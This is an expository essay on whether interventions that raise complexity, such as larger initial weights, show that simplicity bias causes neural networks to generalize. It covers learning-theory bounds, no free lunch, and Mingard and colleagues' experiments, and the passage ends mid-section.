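# Do interventions that raise complexity show that simplicity itself makes neural networks generalize?

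## The causal claim and what could confound it

A neural network is a function that uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error on a set of labelled examples. The target function is the rule from inputs to labels that the network should learn. Generalization is how well the trained network predicts on examples not used in training. Researchers estimate it by holding back some labelled examples and measuring the share the network labels correctly (test accuracy) or incorrectly (test error).

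It isn't obvious why neural networks generalize. Most modern ones are overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than training examples, and they can fit the training data perfectly in a vast number of ways. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) count these ways in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. With C possible labels and T test examples, C^T labellings of the test examples are compatible with a perfect score on the training data. For two labels and 64 test examples, that is 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19. Only one of these labellings is right on all 64 examples, roughly one in 200 billion is right on at least 58, and the average one is right on half of them. Gradient descent can also find functions that generalize badly. As Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) recall in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, it can fit image collections whose labels have been replaced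 with random ones. Yet when the labels are correct, training finds one of the rare functions that generalize well.

A popular answer is simplicity bias, the tendency of a network and its training procedure to yield simple functions among the many that fit the training data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with the task of telling white swans from bears. A rule based on colour gets everything right except the polar bears. A rule based on shape could get nearly everything right, but it needs a much more intricate boundary between the two classes, so simplicity bias favours the colour rule.

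Some of the bias toward simple functions may exist before training starts. The prior over functions is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes a given function. If most of that probability falls on simple functions, the bias after training may come entirely from the prior, or gradient descent may add to it.

Whether a simple rule is a good one depends partly on where the new examples come from. Generalization is in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they don't. For a program trained to read handwritten digits on envelopes from one country, next week's envelopes from that country are an in-distribution test, and envelopes from a place where people put a bar through their sevens are out-of-distribution. A shortcut is a feature (some property of the input) that predicts the label in the training data but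 not in the conditions where the model will be used. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background. Such a classifier can do very well on more photographs from the same collection but fail on a car parked in a field.

Shortcuts are often simple features, so simplicity bias has a mixed reputation. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems because they probably rely on superficial features. Feature suppression, meaning any method that stops a network from relying on features it would otherwise learn first, is a way to apply this advice.

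### Three claims

Much of the early case for the simplicity explanation was correlational. The reasoning was that networks are biased toward simple functions and also generalize, so the bias is presumably the reason they generalize. Mingard and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that earlier work, including some of their own, typically had no way to change the bias by much, so some other property of the network could have produced the good performance.

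The natural remedy is to change the bias on purpose. A complexity-raising intervention is a deliberate change to the initial weights, the architecture, the objective (the quantity that training minimizes) or the data that makes the learned function more complex by some measure. One example is to start from larger random weights, which can push a deep network into the chaotic regime, where it maps similar inputs to increasingly unrelated outputs. After interventions of this kind, test accuracy often falls. People draw at least three different conclusions from such a fall:

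- The accuracy claim: this intervention lowers test accuracy.
- The mechanism claim: it does so by making the learned function more complex.
- The universality claim: simplicity helps whatever the target function is.

The accuracy claim is easy to establish by comparing results across enough random starts. The experimenter chose the size of the initial weights, so no hidden factor can have caused both that choice and the drop in accuracy. The same experiment does not establish the mechanism claim, which is what most people mean when they say that simplicity makes networks generalize. The universality claim needs still more evidence. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical analysis of this literature, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) distinguish having a simplicity bias from that bias being a good one to have. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity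 of an individual function to generalization. Establishing the mechanism claim for photographs of animals could therefore tell us very little about tables of hospital data.

These claims also need different kinds of evidence. In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem with another candidate cause, normalized margin (roughly, how decisively a network classifies its training examples, relative to the size of its weights). They asked whether it always has a causal effect on generalization, and whether it ever does. One counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't always have an effect, and one well-controlled positive case is enough to show that it sometimes does. Many disputes over simplicity come from treating evidence that simplicity sometimes has an effect as evidence that it always does, or from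 treating a case where it has no effect as proof that it never does.

### The causal paths

Suppose someone makes a network's initial weights five times larger and test error rises from 5% to 30%. According to the mechanism claim, the larger weights lead gradient descent to a more complex function, which disagrees with the target on more test examples. But enlarging the weights also changes other things, and at least three of them could raise test error even if complexity had no effect.

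One possible confounder is trainability, which is how readily gradient descent can reduce a network's training error from its current weights. In a badly scaled network, the error signal may explode or fade as it passes back through the layers. Training then stalls, or it takes a hundred times as many steps to approach zero error and ends at weights the original network would never have reached. A network that hasn't learned its training data will also do badly on the test data, and explaining that doesn't require a theory of simplicity.

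Effective capacity is the set of functions that a given network can reach with a given training procedure, which may be smaller than the set it could represent with some setting of its weights. An intervention can shrink this set so much that it no longer contains a good approximation of the target, or enlarge it so much that the training data no longer narrow the choice enough. Either change can hurt generalization, but neither is the same as making the learned function complex. Capacity can fall while complexity rises. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a small, low-capacity class can consist entirely of individually complex functions, and that the classical guarantees for small classes still apply to it.

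Feature learning, the change in a network's internal representations during training, is another possible confounder. If the initial weights are large enough, small adjustments may suffice to fit the labels, leaving the inner layers close to their random starting values. The network might then generalize worse because it never learned to detect useful features such as edges or wheels. Mingard and colleagues, who favour the simplicity explanation, also expect feature learning to be an important part of why deep networks beat other methods on large datasets.

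Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, describe the general problem. When a training setting, a complexity measure and the gap between training and test performance all vary together, the setting may change the complexity, which then changes the gap, or it may change both while the complexity itself has no effect on the gap. Controlling the setting doesn't rule out either explanation, because the experimenter controls the weights and only observes the complexity.

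It is also a little strange to say that complexity causes test error, because both are properties of the same trained function. A more careful version of the claim is that the intervention changes how complex a function training tends to pick, and that this change accounts for the extra errors. Researchers can check this by keeping the target function and the training data the same. If complexity explains the whole effect, networks of equal complexity should make equally many test errors on average, whatever their initial weights. If networks with large initial weights still do worse at equal complexity, then either some of the effect does not go through complexity or the complexity measure is missing something.

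To support the mechanism claim, then, a study has to rule out the other causal paths. It can hold trainability, effective capacity and feature learning constant, or measure them and show that their effects are too weak to produce the drop. This is difficult because the paths can overlap. Slow training might itself cause a network to end up with a complex function, for example because the network fits the last difficult examples one at a time, each adding a small kink to the boundary. A control that removes every difference in training would then also remove part of the effect that the mechanism claim is about.

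### What the complexity measure has to capture

All of this requires a way to measure how complex the learned function is. A complexity measure assigns a number to a function, based on, for example, the length of its outputs after compression, its frequency content, or its sensitivity to small changes in the input. No single measure is the natural one. Description length, for instance, depends on the encoding, and Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a function with a short description in one encoding can have a long description in another.

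A complexity measure can mislead by responding to changes that don't affect a network's classifications. For example, a ten-layer network might have no additive constants and use units that pass positive signals on unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Doubling every weight would multiply its outputs by 2^10, or 1,024, but preserve their signs and order, so every input would keep the same label. A measure based on the raw size of the weights would still increase greatly.

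A measure can also look good because it is a proxy for something else. Jiang and colleagues imagine a measure that captures a network's depth and is otherwise random. They score measures with Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 when a measure ranks networks in the same order as their generalization gaps, 0 when the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 when they are reversed. Across their whole pool of networks, this measure would score 0.362, which looks like a modest success. The score drops to 0.11 when they compare only networks that differ in a single setting and average over the settings.

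*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) describes the link between simplicity and generalization as a conjecture. It states that a useful measure should apply across tasks and architectures, be computable for large trained models, and be something that training can optimize. These are sensible requirements for a tool, but a causal test also needs the measure to respond to whatever feature of the function determines its errors on new inputs. Otherwise, a null result may only mean that the experimenter varied the wrong kind of complexity, and a positive result may mean that the measure tracked a side effect.

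### Four tests

No single experiment is likely to close every path, but four tests separate the stronger studies from the weaker ones.

The networks under comparison should fit their training data equally well and take comparable effort to train. Jiang and colleagues train every network until its training loss reaches the same threshold, which removes the crudest confound. Training effort can still differ, since one network may need twenty passes through the data and another twenty thousand, so a study should also report the number of steps and the share of runs that never reached the threshold. Researchers commonly discard failed runs, and if one setting fails far more often than another, the remaining runs are no longer a fair sample. The amount of training data has to match too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory in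 which networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the training set grows, without any intervention on the network.

If complexity itself harms generalization, generalization should worsen gradually as complexity increases. A long flat stretch followed by a sudden collapse looks more like a training failure. This test is weak by itself, because trainability can also decline gradually. It is much stronger when the experimenter keeps the setting fixed and compares networks that differ only in their random initialization. If the networks that learned more complex functions also make more mistakes, differences between settings can't be the reason. The size of the effect also matters. Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why overparameterized networks generalize at all from the question of how to improve one that already generalizes reasonably well. An intervention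 that lowers accuracy by two points probably bears on the second question.

One check for confounding is whether interventions that work by different means agree. Larger initial weights, a different architecture, an altered objective and altered data have different side effects. If all of them raise test error by about as much as they raise complexity, then complexity is the obvious thing they have in common. If only one does, its side effects are the most likely explanation. Averaging over single settings, which revealed that one measure was tracking depth, applies the same logic to correlations.

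The mechanism claim predicts a crossover, in which raising complexity hurts generalization on simple target functions but helps on complex ones. This is the most telling of the four predictions because the rival explanations don't make it. A network that trains badly, or that has failed to learn useful features, should do worse on complex targets too. With two labels, any fixed set of guesses about the test examples is right exactly half the time on average over every possible target, so a learner that gains on some targets must lose on others. But the losses may be tiny and spread over a huge number of patternless targets that nobody would try to learn, so failing to find a crossover is only mild evidence against the mechanism claim.

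A crossover is a result in which a less biased network generalizes better than a simplicity-biased one on a target that is complex but still learnable. Finding one would be strong evidence for the mechanism claim and would refute the universality claim. A shrinking gap between the two networks is not enough, because every learner falls to chance on a sufficiently random target, so the gap would disappear under almost any explanation for it.

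## Theory of when a preference for simple functions helps

### Counting functions

There are far more complex functions than simple ones, and much of the theory follows from this. Suppose a function's complexity, K, is the length in bits of its shortest description in some fixed language. There are 2^K strings of K bits, so about 2^K functions can have complexity K. That is 8 functions at 3 bits, about a million at 20 and about 10^30 at 100.

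*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023; the preprint of their 2025 paper) studies functions that take seven binary inputs and return one binary output. Each function is a table of 2^7 = 128 output bits, so there are 2^128 functions. For an ideal compressor, half of these tables have the maximum complexity, a quarter are one bit below it, an eighth are two bits below, and so on. A learner that picked a table uniformly at random would pick one from the top ten complexity levels 99.9% of the time.

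Even with training data, this learner, which picks uniformly among the tables that fit, will do no better than chance on rows outside the training set. If 64 of the 128 rows are training examples, 2^64 tables fit them perfectly. Fewer than 2^44 tables in total have a complexity of 43 bits or less, so fewer than one in a million of the tables that fit are that simple, and the learner will almost surely pick a more complex one.

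Now suppose that the prior over functions halves with every extra bit, so that a function of complexity K has a probability proportional to 2^(−K). The total probability at each complexity is then proportional to

2^K × 2^(−K) = 1,

which is the same for every K. A flat total is weaker than it sounds. Before seeing any data, this learner is as likely to pick a function of complexity 100 as one of complexity 10. The prior has only cancelled the numerical advantage of the complex functions, which is what Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias of real networks does.

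A small change in how fast the prior falls upsets this cancellation. If the prior falls as 2^(−aK), the total probability of all functions of complexity K is proportional to 2^((1−a)K). With a = 0.9, the total at K = 100 is 2^10, or about 1,000, times the total at K = 0, even though any particular function of complexity 100 is 2^90 times less likely than the one at complexity 0. So a network can favour each simple function over each complex one and still produce mostly complex functions. Theory alone doesn't settle whether a network produces mostly simple or mostly complex functions. The general result that Mingard and colleagues draw on is an upper limit on a function's probability, of the form 2^(−aK+b), where the constants a and b depend on the system. This limit prevents complex functions from being very probable but doesn't guarantee that every simple function is probable.

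Training data then shift weight toward the functions that fit them. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random training examples with probability 0.9^64, or about 1 in 850. One that is wrong on half of inputs fits them with probability 2^(−64). Giving complex functions a thousand times more initial weight therefore matters if they are wrong on 10% of inputs, but has a negligible effect if they are wrong on half.

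### What the finite-class bound credits

So far this only tells us which functions a learner is likely to pick. The classical link to test error is a bound for a learner that chooses from a finite class H of functions and finds one that makes no training errors. With probability at least 1 − d,

error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / m,

where |H| is the number of functions in the class and m is the number of training examples. The proof is short. A function whose true error is above e fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−em). The class contains at most |H| such functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most |H| exp(−em). Setting this equal to d and solving for e gives the bound. It requires that someone fixed the class before seeing the data, and that new examples come from the same source as the training examples, so it has nothing to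 offer on out-of-distribution generalization.

About 2^21 functions have a complexity of 20 bits or less, and about 2^101 have a complexity of 100 bits or less. For 100 training examples and d = 0.05, the bound is 0.18 for the smaller class and 0.73 for the larger one. With two labels, a bound of 0.73 is useless because random guessing has an error of 0.5. A bound of 0.18 for the larger class would require about 416 examples. Mingard and colleagues saw the same trend when they capped the complexity of the functions an otherwise unbiased learner could choose. Its test error was lowest when the cap equalled the complexity of the target function, and grew linearly as they raised the cap above that. When the cap was below the target's complexity, the learner usually couldn't fit the training data.

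The derivation uses the size of the class but not the complexity of the individual functions. If the class consisted of 2^21 tables of coin flips, fixed in advance, and one of them happened to fit the training data, the guarantee would still be 0.18. Simplicity matters here only because there are few simple functions, so the bound doesn't prove that simplicity itself makes functions generalize.

The same is true of infinite classes, for which the theory replaces the number of functions with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A class with a short formula can still be large by this measure. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the sine curves sin(αx) have one adjustable parameter but an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can reproduce any labelling of suitably placed points.

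To get a guarantee that depends on the individual function, we can give each function h a weight w(h) before training, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The proof still works if ln(1/w(h)) replaces ln|H|. A function with weight 2^(−21) then gets the guarantee of 0.18, and if the weights shrink as description length grows, shorter functions get better guarantees. But a very complicated function also gets a tight guarantee if we give it a large weight before seeing the data. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) discusses how a standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David treats this idea. They offer a version of it as a formal justification of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, then correct themselves, writing that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

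The weighted bound shows how a preference for some functions over others can help a learner generalize. Suppose a learner always returns the highest-weighted function that fits the data. If the labels contain no mistakes, the target itself fits, so the returned function has at least the target's weight, and its error is at most (ln(1/w(target)) + ln(1/d))/m. The learner therefore does well if its preferences happen to favour the target. A preference for simplicity is one way to favour the target, and it works when the target is simple.

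### No free lunch

The functions' weights add up to at most 1, so at most 2^21 of the 2^128 possible functions can have a weight of 2^(−21) or more. Giving simple functions more weight leaves less for the rest.

The same point holds without weights. By the no-free-lunch theorem, every learner makes equally many errors on inputs outside its training set, averaged over all possible target functions. For example, suppose there are three binary inputs, which give eight rows, and the training set contains six of them, all labelled 0. The two missing labels could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. A simplicity-biased learner guesses 00, and a learner with the opposite bias guesses 11. Averaged over the four possible targets, each gets one of the two labels right. The simplicity-biased learner does better only if 00 is more likely than 11, and the training procedure can't make it more likely.

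Simplicity can therefore help only if targets tend to be simple. The claim that simplicity always helps is false, but simplicity itself could still make neural networks generalize, depending on the data.

How worrying this is depends on which targets one expects, since most of the targets in the average have no pattern. Sterkenburg and colleagues also warn against concluding that learning theory offers no general guarantees. It can still guarantee that a learner will probably find nearly the best function in whatever small class someone supplies, though not that the class contains a good one.

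There is some evidence that common image datasets are simple. Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that MNIST's handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and that CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, with 3,072 numbers each, vary along about 35. However, this evidence mostly concerns the inputs, and the labels could depend on even 15 dimensions in a very complicated way.

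*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, by contrast, argues that trivial solutions to many of the problems that interest machine learning researchers are implausible, because nature took millions of years to solve them. These positions are compatible, because the rule that separates cats from dogs can be far simpler than a random lookup table and still much more complex than the simplest rule that fits a particular set of photographs.

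### Alignment between kernel and target

Kernel methods allow a more exact version of this. A kernel method predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs, which is computed with a fixed formula called the kernel. Neural networks behave like kernel methods in the limit of infinite width, where feature learning stops. Each kernel has a set of basic functions, called eigenfunctions, and each eigenfunction has an eigenvalue λ that measures how strongly the kernel method is biased towards it.

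Write the target as a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on. Kernel ridge regression, a standard method, minimizes squared error plus a penalty of strength r on functions that the kernel disfavours. With plentiful data it recovers a share λ/(λ + r) of each component, so the squared error that remains is

Σ cᵢ² (r/(λᵢ + r))².

Having less data has roughly the same effect as increasing r. When r = 0.1 and the target is a single eigenfunction, the remaining error is under 1% of the target's squared size if the eigenvalue is 1, and 83% if it is 0.01. If two such eigenfunctions exchanged eigenvalues, their errors would be exchanged too.

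Complexity doesn't appear in this formula. Popular kernels give large eigenvalues to smooth, slowly varying functions, so they do well on smooth targets, but a kernel that gave large eigenvalues to jagged functions would do just as well on suitably jagged targets. Mingard and colleagues review work, including a 2021 paper by Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, that calls this match between kernel and target "task-model alignment". Error is low when a few of the kernel's eigenfunctions are enough to describe the data. The result doesn't fully apply to ordinary networks, which can change the functions they favour as they learn features.

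### Bennett's argument that complexity has no effect

Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, argues that complexity has no causal influence on generalization, and that the two are correlated because of a confounder, a property he calls weakness.

In Bennett's formalism, a rule is a set of facts that must hold, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of facts. Its complexity is the number of facts in it. Its weakness is the number of consistent statements that include it (counting the rule itself), so a weak rule allows many possibilities. A simpler rule can have lower weakness than a more complex one. For example, a rule made of one fact that contradicts everything else in the vocabulary has a complexity of 1 and a weakness of 1. A rule made of two facts that are compatible with two more has a complexity of 2 and a weakness of 4, because either, both or neither of the extra facts may hold.

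Bennett relies on his earlier proof that preferring the weakest rule is the best way to learn from few examples, and on experiments in which weak rules had generalization rates 110–500% higher than simple ones. He then considers a vocabulary that contains every possible fact. Any combination of facts is itself a fact, so every rule has a version of length 1. All rules are then equally simple, but they still differ in weakness and in how well they generalize. In a finite vocabulary, some rules have no such short version, and if the weak ones happen to have the shortest forms, short rules will generalize well. He thinks real vocabularies tend to be like this because people design programming languages, and evolution shapes organisms, to express versatile rules concisely. He illustrates confounding with the example that people picked up by an ambulance die more often than others because they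 are badly injured.

The point about vocabularies seems right. Rewriting a function in another language changes its length but not its predictions, so length itself can't cause errors. But the mechanism claim is about a preference, which changes the function the learner picks. If weak rules have short forms, a learner that prefers short rules will pick weaker ones and generalize better, and removing the preference will make it generalize worse. Weakness would then explain why a simplicity preference works, and the preference would still be a cause of better generalization, not just a correlate.

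The proof that weakness is optimal also deserves some suspicion because it assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which is very close to the assumption under which the no-free-lunch theorem makes all learners equal. Bennett defines a task as a set of inputs with a set of correct outputs, and a rule is correct for the task if it permits exactly those outputs. For any set of inputs, each rule is therefore correct for exactly one set of outputs. By a plain count, every rule is correct for the same number of tasks, apart from edge cases such as tasks with no correct output. Any advantage for weak rules seems to depend on those edge cases or on another way of counting.

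It is also unclear what weakness would mean for an image classifier, which gives exactly one label to every image and so leaves nothing open. Bennett's confounding result shows only that weakness can produce the correlation between simplicity and generalization in a suitable vocabulary, and he says that part of his account of why vocabularies would be suitable is speculation. His argument is a good reason to distrust such correlations, but it is a much weaker objection to experiments that change the preference for simple functions itself.

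### What is left of Occam's razor

Sterkenburg defends one version of Occam's razor in his 2026 paper and, with Herrmann and Romeijn, criticizes another. He defends regularization, which means accepting some training errors in exchange for simplicity. The learner starts with a very large class of functions, divided in advance into subclasses of increasing VC dimension. It then picks the function with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the function's subclass.

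Sterkenburg argues that this is a clever strategy even for a learner who doesn't believe the truth is simple, because there is much to gain and little to lose. In one of his examples there are 100 nested subclasses, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best function is in the 25th subclass, the error margin in the guarantee is about half what it would be without the division. If the best function appears only in the 100th, the margin is about 2% larger than without the division. The learner has reason to be confident if the chosen function comes from an early subclass and has a low training error. If the training error is high or the function comes from a late subclass, the learner has reason to start again with a different division.

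This defence doesn't cover networks that fit their training data perfectly, since they give up no fit. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random, in both the training data and new data. Even the best possible rule then disagrees with 10% of new labels. A network with no training errors therefore has a gap of at least ten percentage points between training and test error, however much data it is trained on, so no theorem can guarantee a smaller gap. Yet such networks often predict well, which is called benign interpolation.

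The usual explanation of why neural networks generalize is that training tends to find simple functions among those that fit the data perfectly, and that simple functions generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the last step because the classical theorems are about classes of functions, not single functions. In their view, the word "simplicity" hides this problem by making a substantive assumption about the data sound like a familiar rule of method.

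Defenders of the mechanism claim might point to bounds that do apply to individual functions. Lotfi and colleagues (2022), for instance, obtained informative guarantees for real networks by compressing them. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, and that Lotfi and colleagues justify that assumption by appealing to the structure in real datasets. This seems right, as the weighted bound would lead one to expect, but it does little to weaken the mechanism claim. An unconditional theorem that simple functions have low test error would contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, so any true version of the claim has to include an assumption about the data.

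Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to defend such an assumption. One is to claim that the world itself is simple. Chen (2025), for example, proposes treating the simplicity of natural laws as a basic principle of inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general claim hard to believe. The success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but then the world's simplicity can't also independently explain that success.

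Another reply is that people make data simple by how they select, sort and label it. This is plausible for a curated set of photographs in ten classes, but less so for text from the internet, which people do little more than collect.

A more modest reply is to defend the assumption one domain at a time, without a general principle. Batterman and Woodward (2025) do this for images, arguing that real photographs have distinctive higher-order correlations and power-law statistics that deep networks are well suited to exploit. This defense is less general, and it isn't clear that "simplicity" is still the right name for what the networks exploit. But it is the easiest reply to test on networks, because an experimenter can look for a crossover on targets that aren't simple.

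## Experiments that raise complexity through the initial weights

Earlier studies couldn't change the simplicity bias by much. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Mingard and colleagues vary it by changing the size of the random weights from which training starts. This works for some kinds of network but not others, and they use both.

### How large weights weaken the bias

Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed curve called an activation function. The main experiments use tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and is almost straight near zero and almost flat beyond about ±2. If the weights are small, the sums stay near zero, so each layer does little more than mix its inputs, and similar inputs produce similar outputs. Large weights push most sums onto the flat parts, where units output values close to −1 or 1.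 Changing one input then flips the sign of a few units in the first layer, which flips more in the second, and after ten layers the new output may be nearly unrelated to the old one. This is called the chaotic regime, and a function that gives unrelated outputs for similar inputs is usually complex.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ/√N, where N is the width of the layer. In a layer of 40 units, a typical weight is about 0.16 at σ = 1 and about 1.3 at σ = 8. For very deep tanh networks without additive constants, the chaotic regime begins at σ = 1. In their supplement, they work out the extreme case of infinite width, infinite depth and very large weights. The outputs for any two different inputs are uncorrelated in this case, so each of the 2^m ways to label m inputs has the same probability, 2^(−m), and the network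 has no bias towards any labelling. Raising σ moves a real network some way towards this limit.

ReLU units, which pass positive sums on unchanged and set negative ones to zero, behave differently. As in the earlier example of doubled weights, enlarging all the weights of a ReLU network by the same factor leaves its classifications unchanged if the network has no additive constants. Mingard and colleagues confirmed that the prior over functions barely changes with σ in ReLU networks. These networks are therefore useless for varying the simplicity bias, but they are a good control because their weights can be enlarged while the prior stays almost unchanged.

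### The priors before training

The main experiments use the small system from the theory above, in which a function is a table with 128 rows, one for each setting of seven binary inputs. The network has ten hidden layers of 40 units, large enough to compute all 2^128 possible tables. For each value of σ, Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million sets of random weights and recorded which table each network computed. They measured each table's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts the distinct patterns in its string of 128 outputs. The two constant tables score 7, and the most complex table in a large random sample scored 179.

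At σ = 1, a few tables have much of the probability. The prior closely follows an idealized curve on which a table's probability is 1/(128 ln 2) divided by its rank. On this curve, the most common table has a probability of about 1.1%, and the hundredth most common about 0.011%. If all tables were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^(−39). ReLU networks have almost the same prior as tanh networks at σ = 1, so this isn't specific to tanh.

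The prior over complexity is the total probability of all tables at each level of complexity. At σ = 1 it is nearly flat, because each simple table is more probable than each complex one, but there are fewer simple tables, and the two effects roughly cancel. At σ = 8 the prior rises steeply with complexity, so random networks almost always compute complex tables.

Even so, the σ = 8 networks have a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest tables are about 10^25 times as likely as the average table. Each would still turn up only about once in 30 trillion draws, far too rarely to appear in a sample of 100 million, so the estimate relies on extrapolating from more complex tables. They checked the extrapolation on a system with five inputs and about 4.3 billion possible tables. There, the constant tables turned up at σ = 8, and the prior over complexity grew exponentially.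 The experiments therefore compare a bias strong enough to offset the number of complex functions with one too weak to do so, rather than with no bias at all.

### Test errors on simple and complex targets

Mingard and colleagues measured generalization by training a network on 64 rows of a target table and testing it on the other 64. They stopped training as soon as the network got every training row right. They repeated this 1,000 times for each target and weight scale, with new initial weights and a new random set of training rows each time.

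On simple targets, the σ = 8 networks made many more test errors than the σ = 1 networks. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly. As expected, the most common function learned at σ = 1 was typically simpler than the target, while the functions learned at σ = 8 were typically more complex. The results looked much the same when Mingard and colleagues used the same 64 training rows for all 1,000 runs, so the choice of rows doesn't explain them.

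Mingard and colleagues tried several weight scales and depths, and found that the simplicity bias weakened and test error rose gradually as the initial weights got larger or the networks got deeper. One of the journal's referees thought the lower limit of σ = 1 for the weight scale looked arbitrary, and asked what happened at smaller values and whether anything special occurred at the onset of chaos. Mingard and colleagues replied that the transition to chaos is sharp only at infinite depth. With ten layers, the prior over complexity stays roughly the same up to σ = 1 and starts to change noticeably at about σ = 1.5.

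Increasing σ from 0.1 to 1 makes the initial weights ten times larger but hardly changes the prior or the test error. Some networks at σ = 0.5 were very slow to train when Mingard and colleagues used Adam, a variant of gradient descent. Where they have results for these networks, test error closely matches that at σ = 1. Slow training alone therefore doesn't seem to harm generalization here, although some of the curves are incomplete and the missing runs could have been different.

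The choice of targets weakens the comparison somewhat. Each target was a table of 0s with a chosen number of 1s scattered at random, so the simplest targets tend to be tables in which nearly all rows have the same label. If a table has only four 1s, a learner that always answers 0 is wrong on about 3% of rows. Some of the advantage at σ = 1 could therefore come from a preference for tables with mostly one label, which is much narrower than a general preference for simplicity. That preference can't explain all of the advantage, because the σ = 1 networks also learned simple targets with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. With five inputs and only 16 training rows, for instance, they learned a target that copies one of the inputs.

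### Complexity and error in the same network

Mingard and colleagues also plot each trained network's test error against the complexity of the function it learned. The correlation, which the referee who asked about smaller weights called striking, is weaker evidence than it looks, because on a simple target the errors themselves make a table complex. Suppose the target is 0 on every row and a network gets ten test rows wrong at random. Its table then has ten scattered 1s, which the Lempel-Ziv measure scores as more complex than the target. This would happen whatever caused the errors, so a network that generalized badly because of poor training would land in the same part of the plot as one that did so because of a bias toward complex functions.

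A better check is to compare networks that learned equally complex functions from different weight scales. Mingard and colleagues came close to this with an experiment that caps complexity. They increased the training set to 100 rows, which leaves 28 test rows and 2^28 (about 268 million) tables that fit the training data, few enough for a computer to list. An otherwise unbiased learner then picks at random among the tables whose complexity is below the cap. They also trained thousands of networks and discarded those that had learned a function above the cap.

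The unbiased learner's test error grew with the cap. For the networks at σ = 1, the cap made little difference once it was high enough to admit the target, because they rarely learned anything much more complex than the target. This supports the idea that the prior limits complexity much as an explicit cap does.

At σ = 8, however, almost no functions fell under the cap. Among 10,000 samples, the σ = 8 networks learned only functions with a complexity of about 70 or more, and the σ = 1 networks learned only functions at or below about 70. The experiment therefore can't compare the two groups at equal complexity, so it can't separate the effects of weight scale and complexity on test error. The next best evidence would be a correlation between complexity and error within each weight scale, which Mingard and colleagues do not report.

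### Predicting the outcome of training

The strongest evidence for the mechanism claim comes from a calculation that ignores gradient descent. Its starting point is the prior over complexity, P(K), measured on random networks before any training. Mingard and colleagues multiply it by the probability that a good function of complexity K would fit m training examples:

P(K | training data) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − e)^m

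Here e is the share of all rows on which a table disagrees with the target, and the average runs over the five most accurate tables at each complexity. The left side is the predicted share of trained networks that end up with complexity K. The second factor depends only on the target and the amount of data, so any predicted difference between σ = 1 and σ = 8 must come from the prior.

For example, suppose the best tables at some complexity well above the target's are wrong on 5% of rows. Each fits all 64 training rows with probability 0.95^64, or about 1 in 27. This penalty is enough to keep most trained networks close to the target's complexity if the prior is flat, but it hardly matters if the prior makes the higher complexity a million times more probable. In that case, training should mostly yield functions that are too complex. More data helps slowly, since the penalty with 100 training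 rows is still only about 1 in 170.

The predictions captured the main differences between the two kinds of network for three targets and several training set sizes. At a referee's request, Mingard and colleagues added two statistical tests of the agreement. The first used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. It averaged 2.26 between the trained σ = 1 and σ = 8 networks, but 0.27 and 0.28 between predictions and trained networks. In the second, a t-test, the predicted and actual mean complexities differed significantly in all but two cases. The predictions are a good approximation, but with about a thousand runs per distribution, even small errors are statistically significant.

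The formula leaves out gradient descent but still predicts fairly well at σ = 8, where it should do badly if large weights hurt generalization mainly by disrupting gradient descent. This is hard to explain unless the prior has a large influence on what training finds. But the formula predicts the complexity of the learned functions, not their test error. Mingard and colleagues also have no derivation for its main shortcut, which uses the five best tables to represent all tables of the same complexity. They justify the shortcut by its success and by getting similar predictions with one table or fifty.

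Mingard and colleagues also took a network with layers 16,384 units wide, froze everything except the last layer, and trained that layer on the same tables with a squared-error loss. This closely approximates an infinitely wide network, in which the internal representations never change. The learned functions were close in complexity to those from the ordinary small networks. Large initial weights may well reduce feature learning, but a loss of feature learning doesn't seem necessary to explain the pattern on these small tables, because networks without any feature learning produced much the same pattern.

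### Larger weights with an unchanged prior

The referee who asked about smaller weights also asked how the test error of ReLU networks depends on σ. Larger initial weights don't change these networks' prior, so if the mechanism claim is right, their test error should stay about the same. Whether it did depended on the loss function.

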